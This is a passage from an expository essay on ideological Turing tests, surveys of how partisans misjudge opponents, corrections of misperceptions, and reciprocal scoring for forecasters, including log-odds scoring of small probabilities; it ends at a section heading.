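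Ozy Brennan chose social justice as the topic for the 2016 contest because the blog had a good balance of readers for and against it, so each side could supply judges. Entries were open for a week. Brennan allowed neoreactionaries, members of a far-right movement hostile to democracy, to take part, although the blog normally excluded them. The announcement describes a sensible design but includes no pass rates because it was published before anyone had voted.

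### Paid impostors and machine judges

A larger study dealt with several of these problems by paying people and assigning their roles at random. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni ran it with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols, and described it in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. In 2019 they recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans online and randomly assigned each to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because", so about half had to pretend to belong to the other party. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them.

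Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements, some real and some fake, and earned up to $4 for guessing correctly. The researchers scored the readers with a measure called d-prime:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A blog contest needs both H, the share of real statements that readers call real, and F, the share of fake statements that they call real. The formula d′ = z(H) − z(F) combines them, where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If readers accept 70% of the real statements and 70% of the fakes, d′ is zero, even though the impostors have a 70% pass rate. If they accept 80% of the real statements and 50% of the fakes, d′ is about 0.84.

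Readers scored about zero at telling real members of their own party from fake ones, whether they were Democrats or Republicans. They mostly erred by believing fake statements, although Democrats were more suspicious of statements attributed to Republicans. Readers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates, and writers couldn't predict which of their statements readers would believe.

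Mastroianni's conclusion that the two parties seem to understand each other about as well as they understand themselves goes too far. Most Americans know enough slogans to fill 100 words, and one reader of the post objected that a single paragraph, with no chance to ask questions, isn't a Turing test. Someone could also write a convincing Republican statement without knowing what would change a Republican's mind. Mastroianni mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the 2010 US health insurance law, so the result may depend on the issue and the task.

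The fakes differed from the real statements in ways that human readers missed. Nichols trained several statistical models to tell them apart. Some did no better than chance, but one, a form of regression that discards unhelpful features of the text, was right about 70% of the time. Adding BERT, an early language model that turns text into numbers, improved the accuracy further.

In May 2024 the team also gave ChatGPT 48 statements and the same instructions that human readers had received. It was more credulous than the humans, and even accepted a crude parody of a Democrat as sincere. This was one small trial of a model now more than two years old, so it is weak evidence about how current models would judge such statements.

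The 2019 writers had to produce their own text because ChatGPT did not exist yet. A contest that allows language models today may test whether someone can prompt a model, unless the organisers watch people write or question them live.

### What pretending does to the person who pretends

Gamba and colleagues asked whether arguing for the other side changes people's attitudes. Their 203 participants were students at a large American public university. Each had an opinion on at least one of six issues, including abortion rights, student debt relief and transgender athletes, and was willing to discuss it.

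In the debate sessions, software randomly chose about half of the students as pretenders. It then paired each pretender with a student who had the same real opinion and would argue for it honestly. For example, two supporters of abortion rights might debate each other, with one posing as an opponent of abortion rights. Students had 25 minutes to prepare, using any sources, including language models, and then debated for 25 minutes in an anonymous text chat. In the writing sessions, students prepared a case for their own or the opposite side in the same way, but didn't debate it.

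Afterwards the students judged one another's work. At least three read each debate or pair of essays and decided who had argued better and who was pretending. Paid participants got $24 for completing the study and could earn another $24 only if most judges found them both persuasive and authentic. They could earn a further $3 by judging well. Other students received course credit on the same scale.

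The researchers measured opinions on a five-point scale and animosity with a "feeling thermometer", on which students rated from 0 to 100 how warmly they felt towards people on each side of the issue. Students answered before the session, straight after it, and again two to six weeks later. The table gives each change in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. Positive numbers mean warmer feelings or movement away from the student's original opinion. An asterisk marks changes whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

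| Task | Students | Warmth, at once | Warmth, follow-up | Position, at once | Position, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the opposite side | 25 | +0.45* | −0.15 | +0.91* | +0.73* |
| Debated for the opposite side | 75 | +0.26* | +0.37* | +0.61* | +0.50* |
| Wrote for their own side | 27 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| Debated for their own side | 76 | +0.16 | +0.15 | +0.19* | +0.29* |

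(For the immediate change in position after debating the opposite side, the paper's abstract gives +0.51, but its results section gives +0.61.)

Writing for the other side reduced animosity most at first, but the effect had disappeared by the follow-up. Debating for the other side had a smaller effect that was still present weeks later. Opinions changed more than feelings did, and the changes in opinion lasted.

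The evidence for the paper's most striking claim, a lasting drop in animosity, is weaker than it looks. Students who debated for their own side also became a little warmer. The difference between them and the pretenders was 0.11 SD immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD at follow-up, and both confidence intervals include zero. Debating anonymously with a civil opponent might therefore account for much of the benefit. When the researchers analysed each person's change directly, the pretenders' gain in warmth was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that pretending changes opinions is stronger. It had a clear advantage over arguing for one's own side immediately after each task, though at follow-up the advantage was still clear only for writing.

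The comparison between writing and debate is even weaker, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to one or the other. They ran the debates in autumn 2023 and the writing sessions in autumn 2024, so the two groups might have differed for other reasons, such as the political news or the quality of the language models they could consult. Only 52 students took part in the writing sessions. Of the 25 who wrote for the opposite side, 13 answered the follow-up survey, and the claim that writing's effect on animosity fades is based on those 13 people. The sample was also young and 60% liberal.

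### Being convincing did not predict changing

Gamba and colleagues report that 102 of the 203 students passed as authentic, but not how often judges spotted the pretenders. The overall pass rate doesn't measure the judges' skill. Each pair contained one pretender, and judges picked the person they thought was pretending, so about half of the students would pass even if the judges guessed at random. Separate pass rates for pretenders and honest students, as in Libresco's contests, would be more useful.

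The judges' two decisions also seem to have affected each other. About half of the students won on authenticity and about half on argument. If the decisions had been unrelated, roughly 50 students would have won on both, but 70 did. Judges may have assumed that whoever argued better was sincere, or they may have found sincere people more persuasive. Either way, an impostor could gain from a strong argument that real holders of the view don't use, especially since the judges were other students in the session and didn't have to hold the view.

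Students who did well with the judges did not change more than the others. Those who passed as authentic warmed by 0.12 SD less than the rest immediately afterwards (confidence interval −0.53 to +0.28). The opinions of those who won on both counts initially shifted 0.28 SD less, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

The researchers suggest that preparing the arguments is what changes people, whether or not anyone finds the result convincing. Under the more obvious explanation, that people soften once they understand the other side, the best imitators should soften most. The data fit the researchers' idea but don't establish it, because the intervals are wide and the analysis pools pretenders with students who argued for their own side, for whom seeming authentic has nothing to do with understanding an opponent. A student can still come away warmer and more moderate after an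 imitation that fooled nobody, so organisers can't use a change of heart in place of a test score to judge whether people understand their opponents.

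## Surveys that ask people to predict their opponents' answers

A survey can test how well people understand their opponents without asking anyone to pretend. People answer a questionnaire as themselves, then answer it again as they think a typical member of the other side would. Researchers compare these guesses with the other side's actual answers. Matuschak describes the same exercise with a single partner instead of a whole group.

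A survey measures the size and direction of the error on every question, whereas a vote on an impostor produces one verdict, which depends on the jury and on how well the impostor writes. A survey can also have people predict their own side's answers, and comparing their errors with outsiders' errors shows how much comes from being an outsider. But surveys of this kind record positions, not reasons. A conservative who correctly guessed that most liberals want a higher minimum wage would be marked correct even if he believed they wanted it out of envy.

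### A study of moral stereotypes

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, gave this task to 2,212 American visitors to Project Implicit, a website that runs psychology studies. The participants were 1,174 liberals, 538 moderates and 500 conservatives.

The questionnaire covers five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which includes disgust at acts people find degrading. In one half, people rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone did something disgusting, is to deciding whether something is wrong. In the other half, they rate their agreement with statements like "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself". People could answer each half as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative, and each person got four of these six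 versions at random.

Participants got the direction of the differences right. Liberals do care more about harm and fairness, and conservatives do care more about loyalty, authority and purity. But participants exaggerated. Averaging the differences in the paper's results table, the typical liberal and typical conservative they imagined were 1.34 points apart on a six-point scale, while real liberals and conservatives were 0.68 apart. Even people who placed themselves at the two ends of the political spectrum were only 1.00 apart. (The paper's text gives somewhat different averages: 1.41, 0.57 and 0.98.)

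The table below shows each group's average error in standard deviations. A plus sign means people overestimated how much the group cares. The averages combine comparisons with the study's own participants and with a nationally representative survey of 1,001 people.

| What people had to guess | Liberals' error | Moderates' error | Conservatives' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives on harm and fairness | −0.98 | −0.48 | −0.34 |
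| Conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity | +0.55 | +0.28 | +0.34 |
| Liberals on harm and fairness | +0.40 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Liberals on loyalty, authority and purity | −0.62 | −0.17 | −0.46 |

Liberals made the largest average error in every row. The conservatives' average of −0.08 understates their errors, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. For example, they underestimated how relevant liberals find harm by 0.66 standard deviations, but guessed slightly too high on some other questions. Liberals still did clearly worse, because their errors about how much conservatives care about harm and fairness were all in the same direction.

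This finding weakens Krugman's claim that liberals understand conservatives better than conservatives understand liberals. It doesn't quite refute the claim, because he was talking about the ability to explain an argument, which a rating doesn't test. Liberals were also the least accurate about liberals, so part of their error came from an exaggerated picture of both sides.

Graham and colleagues had suggested beforehand why liberals might do worse. Liberals who don't see loyalty, authority or purity as moral matters may conclude that conservatives support harsh-looking policies because they don't care who gets hurt. Someone who believes that will misjudge what the disagreement depends on. Conservatives' actual ratings of the relevance of harm averaged 3.43 and liberals' averaged 4.00, but participants as a whole guessed 2.46 for conservatives. If the real difference is that small, callousness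 is a poor explanation. A dispute over welfare payments may depend more on a factual question, such as whether the payments discourage work, though the survey can't establish the actual reason.

### Whether liberals are generally less accurate

The conservatives in the 2012 study may have understood liberals better than most conservatives do. Graham and colleagues note that this might be true of conservatives who live in mostly liberal places, and they didn't measure where their participants lived or whom they knew.

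Later evidence is mixed and comes from different tasks. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, people judged moral dilemmas as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. Each side thought its own members paid more attention to moral rules than its opponents did, a medium to large bias (0.45 to 0.83 standard deviations). When people answered as themselves, liberals and conservatives didn't reliably differ in how much attention they paid to moral rules.

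Cooper, Fahey and Jones (2025), in the British study *Biased perceptions of public opinion don't define echo chambers*, paid 476 people to guess how the UK population had answered 20 questions in earlier national surveys. Left-wing liberals were more accurate, and so were people at both extremes of the left–right scale. However, the participants were guessing the views of the whole country, which is easier than guessing opponents' views for someone who knows a lot about politics but little about their opponents.

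Cooper and colleagues also dealt with a problem that affects any survey of this kind. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% looks like an expert whenever opinion happens to be evenly split. They therefore scored each guess by how hard it would be to do as well by chance:

information in a guess = −log₂(share of possible guesses that are at least as good)

Suppose a question has two possible answers and people guess in whole percentages. If the truth is 50%, a guess of 45% is five points out, and 11 of the 101 possible guesses are at least as close, so it scores 3.2 bits. If the truth is 100%, a guess of 95% is also five points out, but only 6 guesses are at least as close, so it scores 4.1 bits. The researchers then subtract the average score of a random guess.

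*Beliefs about Childhood Vaccination in the United States*, a study of a single issue, fits the 2012 result better. In that study, liberals overestimated how much conservatives, the general public and even other liberals differed from them. It is still too early to say that liberals are worse at predicting their opponents in general. The 2012 gap may be partly due to the choice of moral questions or to who visits Project Implicit.

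### False polarization and projection

False polarization means guessing that the other side's views are further from one's own than they are. Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy*, found a large amount of it in two studies of 2,200 Americans. In the first, Democrats rated the importance of things like fraud-free elections at 90.24 out of 100 on average, and Republicans rated it at 88.59. The real gap was less than two points, but Democrats guessed that it was about 32, and Republicans made the same mistake about Democrats.

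Projection is the opposite error, in which people guess that others' views are closer to their own than they really are. In the 2012 moral study, for example, liberals rated the relevance of harm at 4.00 on average and conservatives rated it at 3.43. Conservatives guessed 0.66 standard deviations too low for the typical liberal, erring towards their own average.

The same conservatives showed false polarization about purity, in the same half of the questionnaire. The actual averages were 2.33 for liberals and 3.02 for conservatives. Conservatives again guessed too low for liberals, by 0.69 standard deviations, but this time the error made liberals seem further from conservatives than they were.

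One person can make both errors without having two biases. Suppose a conservative underestimates how much liberals care about morality in general. Her low guesses make liberals seem more like her on harm, which they care about more than she does, and less like her on purity, which they care about less. This can't fully explain the errors, because conservatives' guesses about how relevant liberals find fairness were almost exactly right on average. But it shows that the two labels describe whether a guess makes the other side seem too similar or too different, without explaining why the guess is wrong.

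Ana, the hypothetical forecaster who correctly predicted Ben's 10%, made both errors. She assumed that he shared her confidence in the step from scaling to AGI, which was projection, and that he thought scaling much less likely to continue than he did, which was false polarization. The two errors cancelled out in her headline prediction.

### How much of the exaggeration is real

Some of the false polarization in surveys may come from how researchers ask the questions. According to The Bulwark's *Is the Other Party “the Enemy”?*, Democrats in a 2024 More in Common survey guessed that 47% of Republicans would agree that violence against Democrats was now justified, but 13% did. 47% is also roughly what people would say if they had no idea and picked the middle of the scale. When the true answer is close to zero, nearly all careless guesses are too high. Carelessness can't fully explain Pasek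 and colleagues' result, because it should have lowered guesses about both parties, and Democrats guessed much lower for Republicans than for Democrats.

Lelkes, in *American partisans misperceive the diversity, not the extremity, of other partisans' attitudes*, argues that inattentive participants and a popular way of measuring perceptions have made partisans seem to exaggerate each other's extremity considerably more than they do. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl, in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, find that partisans' main error is instead to think that members of a party hold much the same views. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2024) reported that this study found little evidence that Americans overestimate how extreme the average Democrat or Republican is.

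People may also misinterpret the word "typical". Druckman, Klar and colleagues argue in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* that people who hear "Democrats" or "the Republican Party" picture committed ideologues who follow politics closely. A guess may describe those people quite accurately and still be wrong about the average voter. Graham and colleagues anticipated this objection and also compared guesses with the answers of the most liberal and most conservative participants. On most questions, the imagined gap was larger than even the gap between those two groups.

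### What happens when people learn the real answers

If misjudging opponents sustains a disagreement, correcting the mistake should reduce it. Ruggeri, Većkalov and colleagues tested this with 10,207 people in 26 countries in *The general fault in our fault lines*. Participants read about one group proposing a change that could disadvantage another. The researchers adapted the proposals to local politics, using voting districts in Canada, for example, and water tariffs in Sudan (Columbia Public Health, *Political Polarization*). Participants overestimated how negatively their opponents felt. After learning the real answers, they attributed less hostile motives to their opponents.

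The most recent large test took place around Brazil's 2022 election. In *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information*, Petherick, Ramos and colleagues (2026) surveyed supporters of the two main presidential candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses. The survey found that 46% of Lula's supporters wanted abortion to be legal in the first three months of pregnancy. Bolsonaro's supporters guessed 81%, and Lula's own supporters guessed 60%.

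The researchers then told a randomly chosen group the real figures for both camps. Before the election, people had rated their own side about 55 points more likeable than the other side on a 100-point scale. Learning the abortion figures narrowed the gap by 6.66 points, and figures about Amazon deforestation narrowed it by 4.32. Figures about university quotas for poor, black and indigenous students had no clear effect on liking.

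Some people also changed their own opinions. Support for legal abortion among Lula's supporters fell by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. They had overestimated support for it on their own side, so they may have moved towards their side's actual view after learning it. But this result comes from comparing the same people before and after they saw the figures, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The study measured the effects of each correction only within the same survey, so they may not have lasted.

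American results give more reason for doubt. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, followed 9,810 people and found that their guesses about the other party changed a lot from one survey to the next. If people hold these beliefs loosely, the beliefs probably don't cause much of their hostility, and a correction could wear off within a month. The researchers also combined 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and found weak evidence that corrections work. In their own preregistered experiments with 2,846 people, changing what participants believed about the other party had no consistent effect on animosity or support for political violence.

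The University of Michigan describes an experiment in which participants thought members of their own party were about 20% more competent and trustworthy than members of the other party. Accurate information about how the two groups had performed reduced that difference by more than 60%, but participants' feelings towards the other party hardly changed.

Corrections may have a larger effect on people's policy views. The Monkey Cage (2016), a political science blog, described an experiment in which people who learned the real average positions of liberals and conservatives later gave opinions that were 8–13% more moderate. They hadn't learned the reasons for those positions, so a change of opinion after a correction doesn't show that anyone has found a crux.

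### What carries over to forecasters

Forecasters paid to take part in a study are less likely than ordinary survey participants to click through without thinking, but payment can't give them knowledge they lack. Mastroianni paid his readers for accuracy, and they still couldn't tell real party members from impostors.

Reading the other side should help forecasters predict its views, but that depends on whom they have read. People who write long essays about AI timelines may hold stronger views than the rest of their camp, much like the committed ideologues who come to mind when Americans think about a party. A forecaster who knows those essays well could still put the camp's median too far from her own forecast. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity of "typical" by asking for the median of a particular group of people who have already given their forecasts. They can also ask how widely those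 forecasts are spread, since survey participants were so bad at judging diversity, and have each forecaster predict her own camp's forecasts as a baseline.

Probabilities near zero raise the same problem as the question about political violence. If a camp's median forecast is 1%, outsiders can hardly guess too low, so even random errors will make them seem to overestimate it. That overestimate will look like projection if the outsider's own forecast is 30%, and like false polarization if it is 0.1%.

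Correcting a forecaster's guess also affects her differently from correcting a voter's. A voter who learns that fewer than half of Lula's supporters want legal abortion learns something about those supporters, but little about whether abortion should be legal. If a forecaster learns that well-informed people give transformative AI by 2040 a 10% chance, she has some evidence about when it will arrive, and she might sensibly move her own number towards theirs without learning any of their reasons. To test whether she understands the other camp, researchers should therefore record her own forecast and her prediction of theirs before showing her the real figures. They should then ask her to predict the camp's answer to a conditional question she hasn't seen.

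## How predictions of other people's forecasts are scored

To score a forecaster's guess of the other camp's forecasts, researchers can use a rule from reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues designed this method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for a different purpose, which was to reward accuracy when nobody can check the answer.

A forecasting tournament normally waits for events and then rewards whoever came closest. This is slow even for ordinary questions. *The forecasting proficiency test*, from Telling the Future, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Other questions can't be scored this way at all, because no forecaster will live to learn how many people pandemics kill over the next century, and nobody can observe how many lives a law would have saved if Congress had passed it. Other people's forecasts, however, are available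 within days. A score based on them is called an intersubjective measure, because it compares a forecaster's answers with other people's judgments instead of with events.

Reciprocal scoring works like this:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters who have done well on questions with known answers.
2. The organiser splits them into two panels that don't talk to each other.
3. Each forecaster predicts the median of the other panel's forecasts.
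4. The organiser works out both medians and pays each forecaster more the closer she came to the other panel's.

The other panel's forecasts are themselves guesses about the first panel, so events never enter the calculation. The prize falls with the square of the distance:

prize = A − B × (prediction − other panel's median)²

The organiser chooses the amounts A and B. If the other panel's median is 10%, a forecaster who says 12% is off by 2 points and loses 4B, while one who says 20% is off by 10 points and loses 100B. Squaring the error also rewards hedging. Someone who thinks the median is equally likely to be 10% or 30% does best on average by saying 20%, even though she is sure the median is not 20%.

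In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They score higher for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

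Such a prize may not give forecasters a reason to work hard. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick Google search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In this simplified example, they win a large prize if all three give the same answer and nothing otherwise.

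If all three answer 0, they all win, and anyone who switches to a better answer loses the prize for everybody. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. It is also an equilibrium if all three answer 100 million, or if all three answer 500 million. The organiser can't pay only for the good equilibrium, because she doesn't know that 500 million is the careful answer and is still trying to find that out.

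Now suppose that Anna always does the modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does, though not necessarily who. Suppose also that everyone who does the modelling gets the same number, and that the prize is worth the effort. A lazy answer can no longer match Anna's, so Bob and Charlie have to do the modelling too, and only the third equilibrium is left.

This argument depends on the rule that everyone must match, which real tournaments don't use. With two panels of fifty and a prize based on the median, if everyone except Anna answers 0, both medians are 0 and each of the other 99 still does best by answering 0. Under the median rule, a forecaster has reason to work hard only if they believe that most of the other panel is doing so.

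A second model in the paper avoids the problem by assuming that every forecaster cares at least a little about the truth. Her satisfaction is:

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is her forecast, θ is the true answer, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. The weight α is how much she cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. Her best forecast is then a weighted average:

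f = [α × (her estimate of the truth) + π × (her estimate of the others' average)] / (α + π)

If a forecaster thinks the others' information is as good and as unbiased as hers, her estimate of their average is the same as her estimate of the truth, so she reports what she believes. It also isn't stable for everyone to give a lazy answer such as 0. If everyone else said 0, she would say a little above 0 because she cares about being right. The others can work that out and will go a little higher themselves, and so on up to their honest estimates.

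Forecasters can still go wrong in ways the model leaves out. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that if a tournament has many weak forecasters, the good ones will predict the weak forecasters' answer, and everyone will converge on it. This is why Karger and colleagues want to use superforecasters, who have proven records and know that the others do too. Two friends on different panels could also agree on a number by phone. The proposed defences are to hide who is on which panel and to use more than two panels.

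Private information is harder to deal with. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, explains why, using a game in which two players win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", since her partner probably won't know the species. Similarly, a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if she thinks the other panel hasn't seen it.

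Karger and colleagues answer that large panels miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one reader can't move the median without persuading much of her panel, so the argument holds only if members share what they find and listen to each other.

### A test against ordinary scoring

Karger and colleagues tested in a preregistered experiment whether people forecast as well when their reward depends on other forecasters as when it depends on events. In early June 2021, 1,479 people recruited online predicted ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each, they gave a best guess and four other values showing their uncertainty. The researchers dropped 195 people who failed attention checks, rushed or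 gave impossible answers, leaving 1,284.

The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy. Another competed for the same prizes based on how close their answers were to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. The researchers told the third group, the control, that its winners would be chosen by lottery.

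The table shows the median error in each group. The researchers set the control group's average error at zero and measured each person's error in standard deviations from it, so lower numbers mean greater accuracy. The control group's median is below zero because a few very inaccurate forecasts raise its average.

| Group | People | Error, best guess | Error, all five values | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
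| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The standard errors for the three large groups are about 0.05. On best guesses, reciprocal scoring did not differ significantly from accuracy scoring (p = 0.40) and beat the control group (p = 0.001). When the researchers counted all five values, reciprocal scoring still beat the control group but did slightly worse than accuracy scoring (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract omits this difference and describes the two methods as equally accurate.

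The experiment is a weaker test of reciprocal scoring than it sounds. As Lehmann notes, the participants all predicted a separate panel of experts, who were trying to predict reality, instead of forming two groups that predicted each other. The instructions also told them that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, because superforecasters are very accurate, which removes the puzzle Anna, Bob and Charlie faced. The control group was told to answer as if chatting with friends, so some of its disadvantage may come from the instructions instead of the missing prize.

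The participants weren't especially good at predicting the superforecasters, either. The superforecasters' median for new cases in India was about 75,000. The group trying to match them said about 122,000, which was further off than the 118,000 from the group trying to predict the real figure. For the number of earthquakes, the superforecasters said 180, and the two groups said 133 and 130. It looks as though people asked for the superforecasters' number mostly gave their own best guess, as they should under the theory. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can predict a group that they know disagrees with them.

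All the questions also resolved within four weeks. The method relies on the superforecasters' reputation, which comes from short-range questions like these. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extending track records to long-range questions as an open problem.

### Thirteen COVID-19 policies

The second study used reciprocal scoring for its intended purpose. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each, 22 of whom were in the final sample. The forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how each of 13 federal measures would change the total. Eleven were single policies, such as a mask mandate or a $20 billion vaccine prize, and two were bundles of policies. Forecasters worked alone for the first four days of the two-week tournament, and then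 could discuss the questions within their own team.

The researchers told everyone to assume that each policy took effect immediately. Otherwise, a forecaster who was sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when a pandemic is bad. The same problem arises when people use conditional forecasts to look for cruxes. If a forecaster's estimate of AI risk rises when she assumes strict regulation, she may think that governments would regulate strictly because AI was dangerous, rather than that regulation would make it more dangerous.

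The teams largely agreed on how to rank the policies by lives saved. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.83 for 2020, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0.85 for 2021, though the researchers asked about only five of the policies for that year. The teams agreed less about the optimistic and pessimistic ends of the range for 2020 (0.60 at the 25th percentile and 0.74 at the 75th). In the two teams' combined forecasts, a bundle of a mask mandate, mass mask production and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, with about 48,000 lives saved in 2020. The stay-at-home order came second, with 27,500, and the vaccine prize came last, with none.

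Nobody can check those figures, but the forecasts of total deaths could be checked and were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths and saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the country had already recorded almost 317,000 that year by the end of September. These errors show that reciprocal scoring can't stop good forecasters from making the same mistake. The policy rankings may still be right, since someone can misjudge the size of a pandemic and still know which measures work best.

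Karger and colleagues compared the rankings with later research. Bans on large gatherings ranked near the bottom in the tournament and also looked weak in a study of 114 European areas. Stay-at-home orders did worse in several later studies than the forecasters had expected, perhaps because the hypothetical order was stricter than most real ones. Astral Codex Ten doubted that such matches were impressive, because forecasters could have found the best paper on the subject and reported its results. If both teams did that, it would also explain why they agreed.

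In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed it said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. The most common reason given for departing from true beliefs was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Four people had thought the other team might be biased in a particular direction. So some forecasters were predicting people instead of events, even though both teams came from the same pool and had good reason to trust each other.

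Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers to questions whose answers can't be checked. He calls the results of both studies very promising but concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend using the methods.

### Similar panels and opposed camps

To produce the truth, reciprocal scoring relies on each forecaster expecting careful people on the other panel to reach the same conclusion she would. That expectation is reasonable when the panels are alike, but not when everyone on one panel expects transformative AI within ten years and nobody on the other expects it this century.

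*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which forecasters make predictions one after another, and most are paid according to the last forecaster's prediction, since she has seen all the others. Its proof that forecasters do best by being honest explicitly assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. But Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two rational people with a common prior can't keep disagreeing once their probabilities are common knowledge between them. Camps that have read each other's forecasts for years and still disagree are therefore unlikely to meet the proof's conditions.

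Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of some disaster is 20% but expects the other camp to say 1%. Under the weighted-average formula, she will answer 10.5% if she cares equally about the truth and the prize, and 2.9% if she cares nine times as much about the prize. Neither answer is her own forecast or her honest guess about the other camp, so researchers can't learn much from either. They can avoid this by asking for her forecast and her guess separately and paying only for the guess.

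The guess then measures how well she knows the other camp. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022) treat this kind of guessing as a threat to the method. They imagine a forecaster who believes the other panel is full of "crazy China hawks" obsessed with biological war, and who copies what she thinks they will say without doing any research. They want to prevent this by keeping forecasters from guessing the other panel's leanings. In an ideological Turing test, though, the task is to predict what the hawks will say, and the researcher wants to know whether the forecaster's picture of them is right.

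The 2021 paper mentions a version for groups whose differences are already known. Scoblic and colleagues identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would forecast. Karger and colleagues say that predicting each school's forecasts should make mistakes easier to trace, because the researcher can see which school the forecaster misread. The hard part is turning a school's verbal arguments into probabilities.

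Their 2022 report also suggests an exercise for two factions that disagree about whether to restrict dangerous research. One thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that new weapons will outpace defences, and the other puts it at 999 in 1,000. Each faction predicts the other's guess about what an impartial panel of scientists would say. The researcher then asks how far the probability would have to move before each faction changed its mind about the restrictions. In the report's example, the first faction would switch sides if the chance rose to just 10 in 1,000. The answers show whether the probability is a crux and at what value each faction would switch, which a score for predicting the other side's guess can't show. The report says the factions would converge "in theory", but it doesn't test this.

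When similar panels agree, they may have found the truth or made the same mistake. If a forecaster accurately predicts an opposed camp's forecasts, her accuracy isn't evidence that the camp is right, and she may not know its reasons, as Ana didn't know Ben's. Researchers later collected predictions of other people's forecasts in a 2022 tournament that covered AI risk. Many of the probabilities were so small that the choice of scale greatly affected the results.

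### Why small probabilities need log-odds

Suppose a group's median forecast for a catastrophe is 0.38% and an outsider guesses that it is 3%. Her guess is off by only 2.62 percentage points, but it is about eight times the group's forecast (roughly 1 in 33 rather than 1 in 263), so she greatly overestimates how worried the group is.

A guess of 3% when the truth is 0.38% would score the same under the squared-distance prize as a guess of 53% when the truth is 50.38%, because both are 2.62 points too high. Measured in odds, p/(1−p), the first guess is too high by a factor of about 8 (about 0.0309 instead of 0.0038), while the second is only 11% too high.

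Log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), turn such factors into distances:

error in log-odds = ln(guess/(1 − guess)) − ln(actual/(1 − actual))

For the guess of 3%, the error is −3.48 − (−5.57), or about 2.09. Raising e to the power of 2.09 gives the factor of 8. The error is positive when the guess is too high and negative when it is too low.

In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues recommend a similar change of scale for scoring forecasts of rare disasters against what happens. The usual squared penalty runs from 0 to 2. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets 1.96 and someone who gave it 0.1% gets 1.996, although the second person thought it a tenth as likely. A logarithmic score separates them more, at −4.6 and −6.9. The market that Srinivasan and colleagues propose uses a logarithmic score to compare one forecast with another. Under that score, the penalty for guessing 3% when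 the other forecast is 0.38% is about 14 times the penalty for guessing 53% when it is 50.38%.

Log-odds have drawbacks too. A guess of 0% produces an infinite error, so researchers have to replace it with a small number, and their choice of number affects the result. People are also unreliable with tiny probabilities. A forecaster who writes 0.01% one day and 0.001% the next may not have changed their mind, but the odds differ tenfold, which is a large difference in log-odds. Reporting errors in both percentage points and log-odds is safest.

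### A measure of projection

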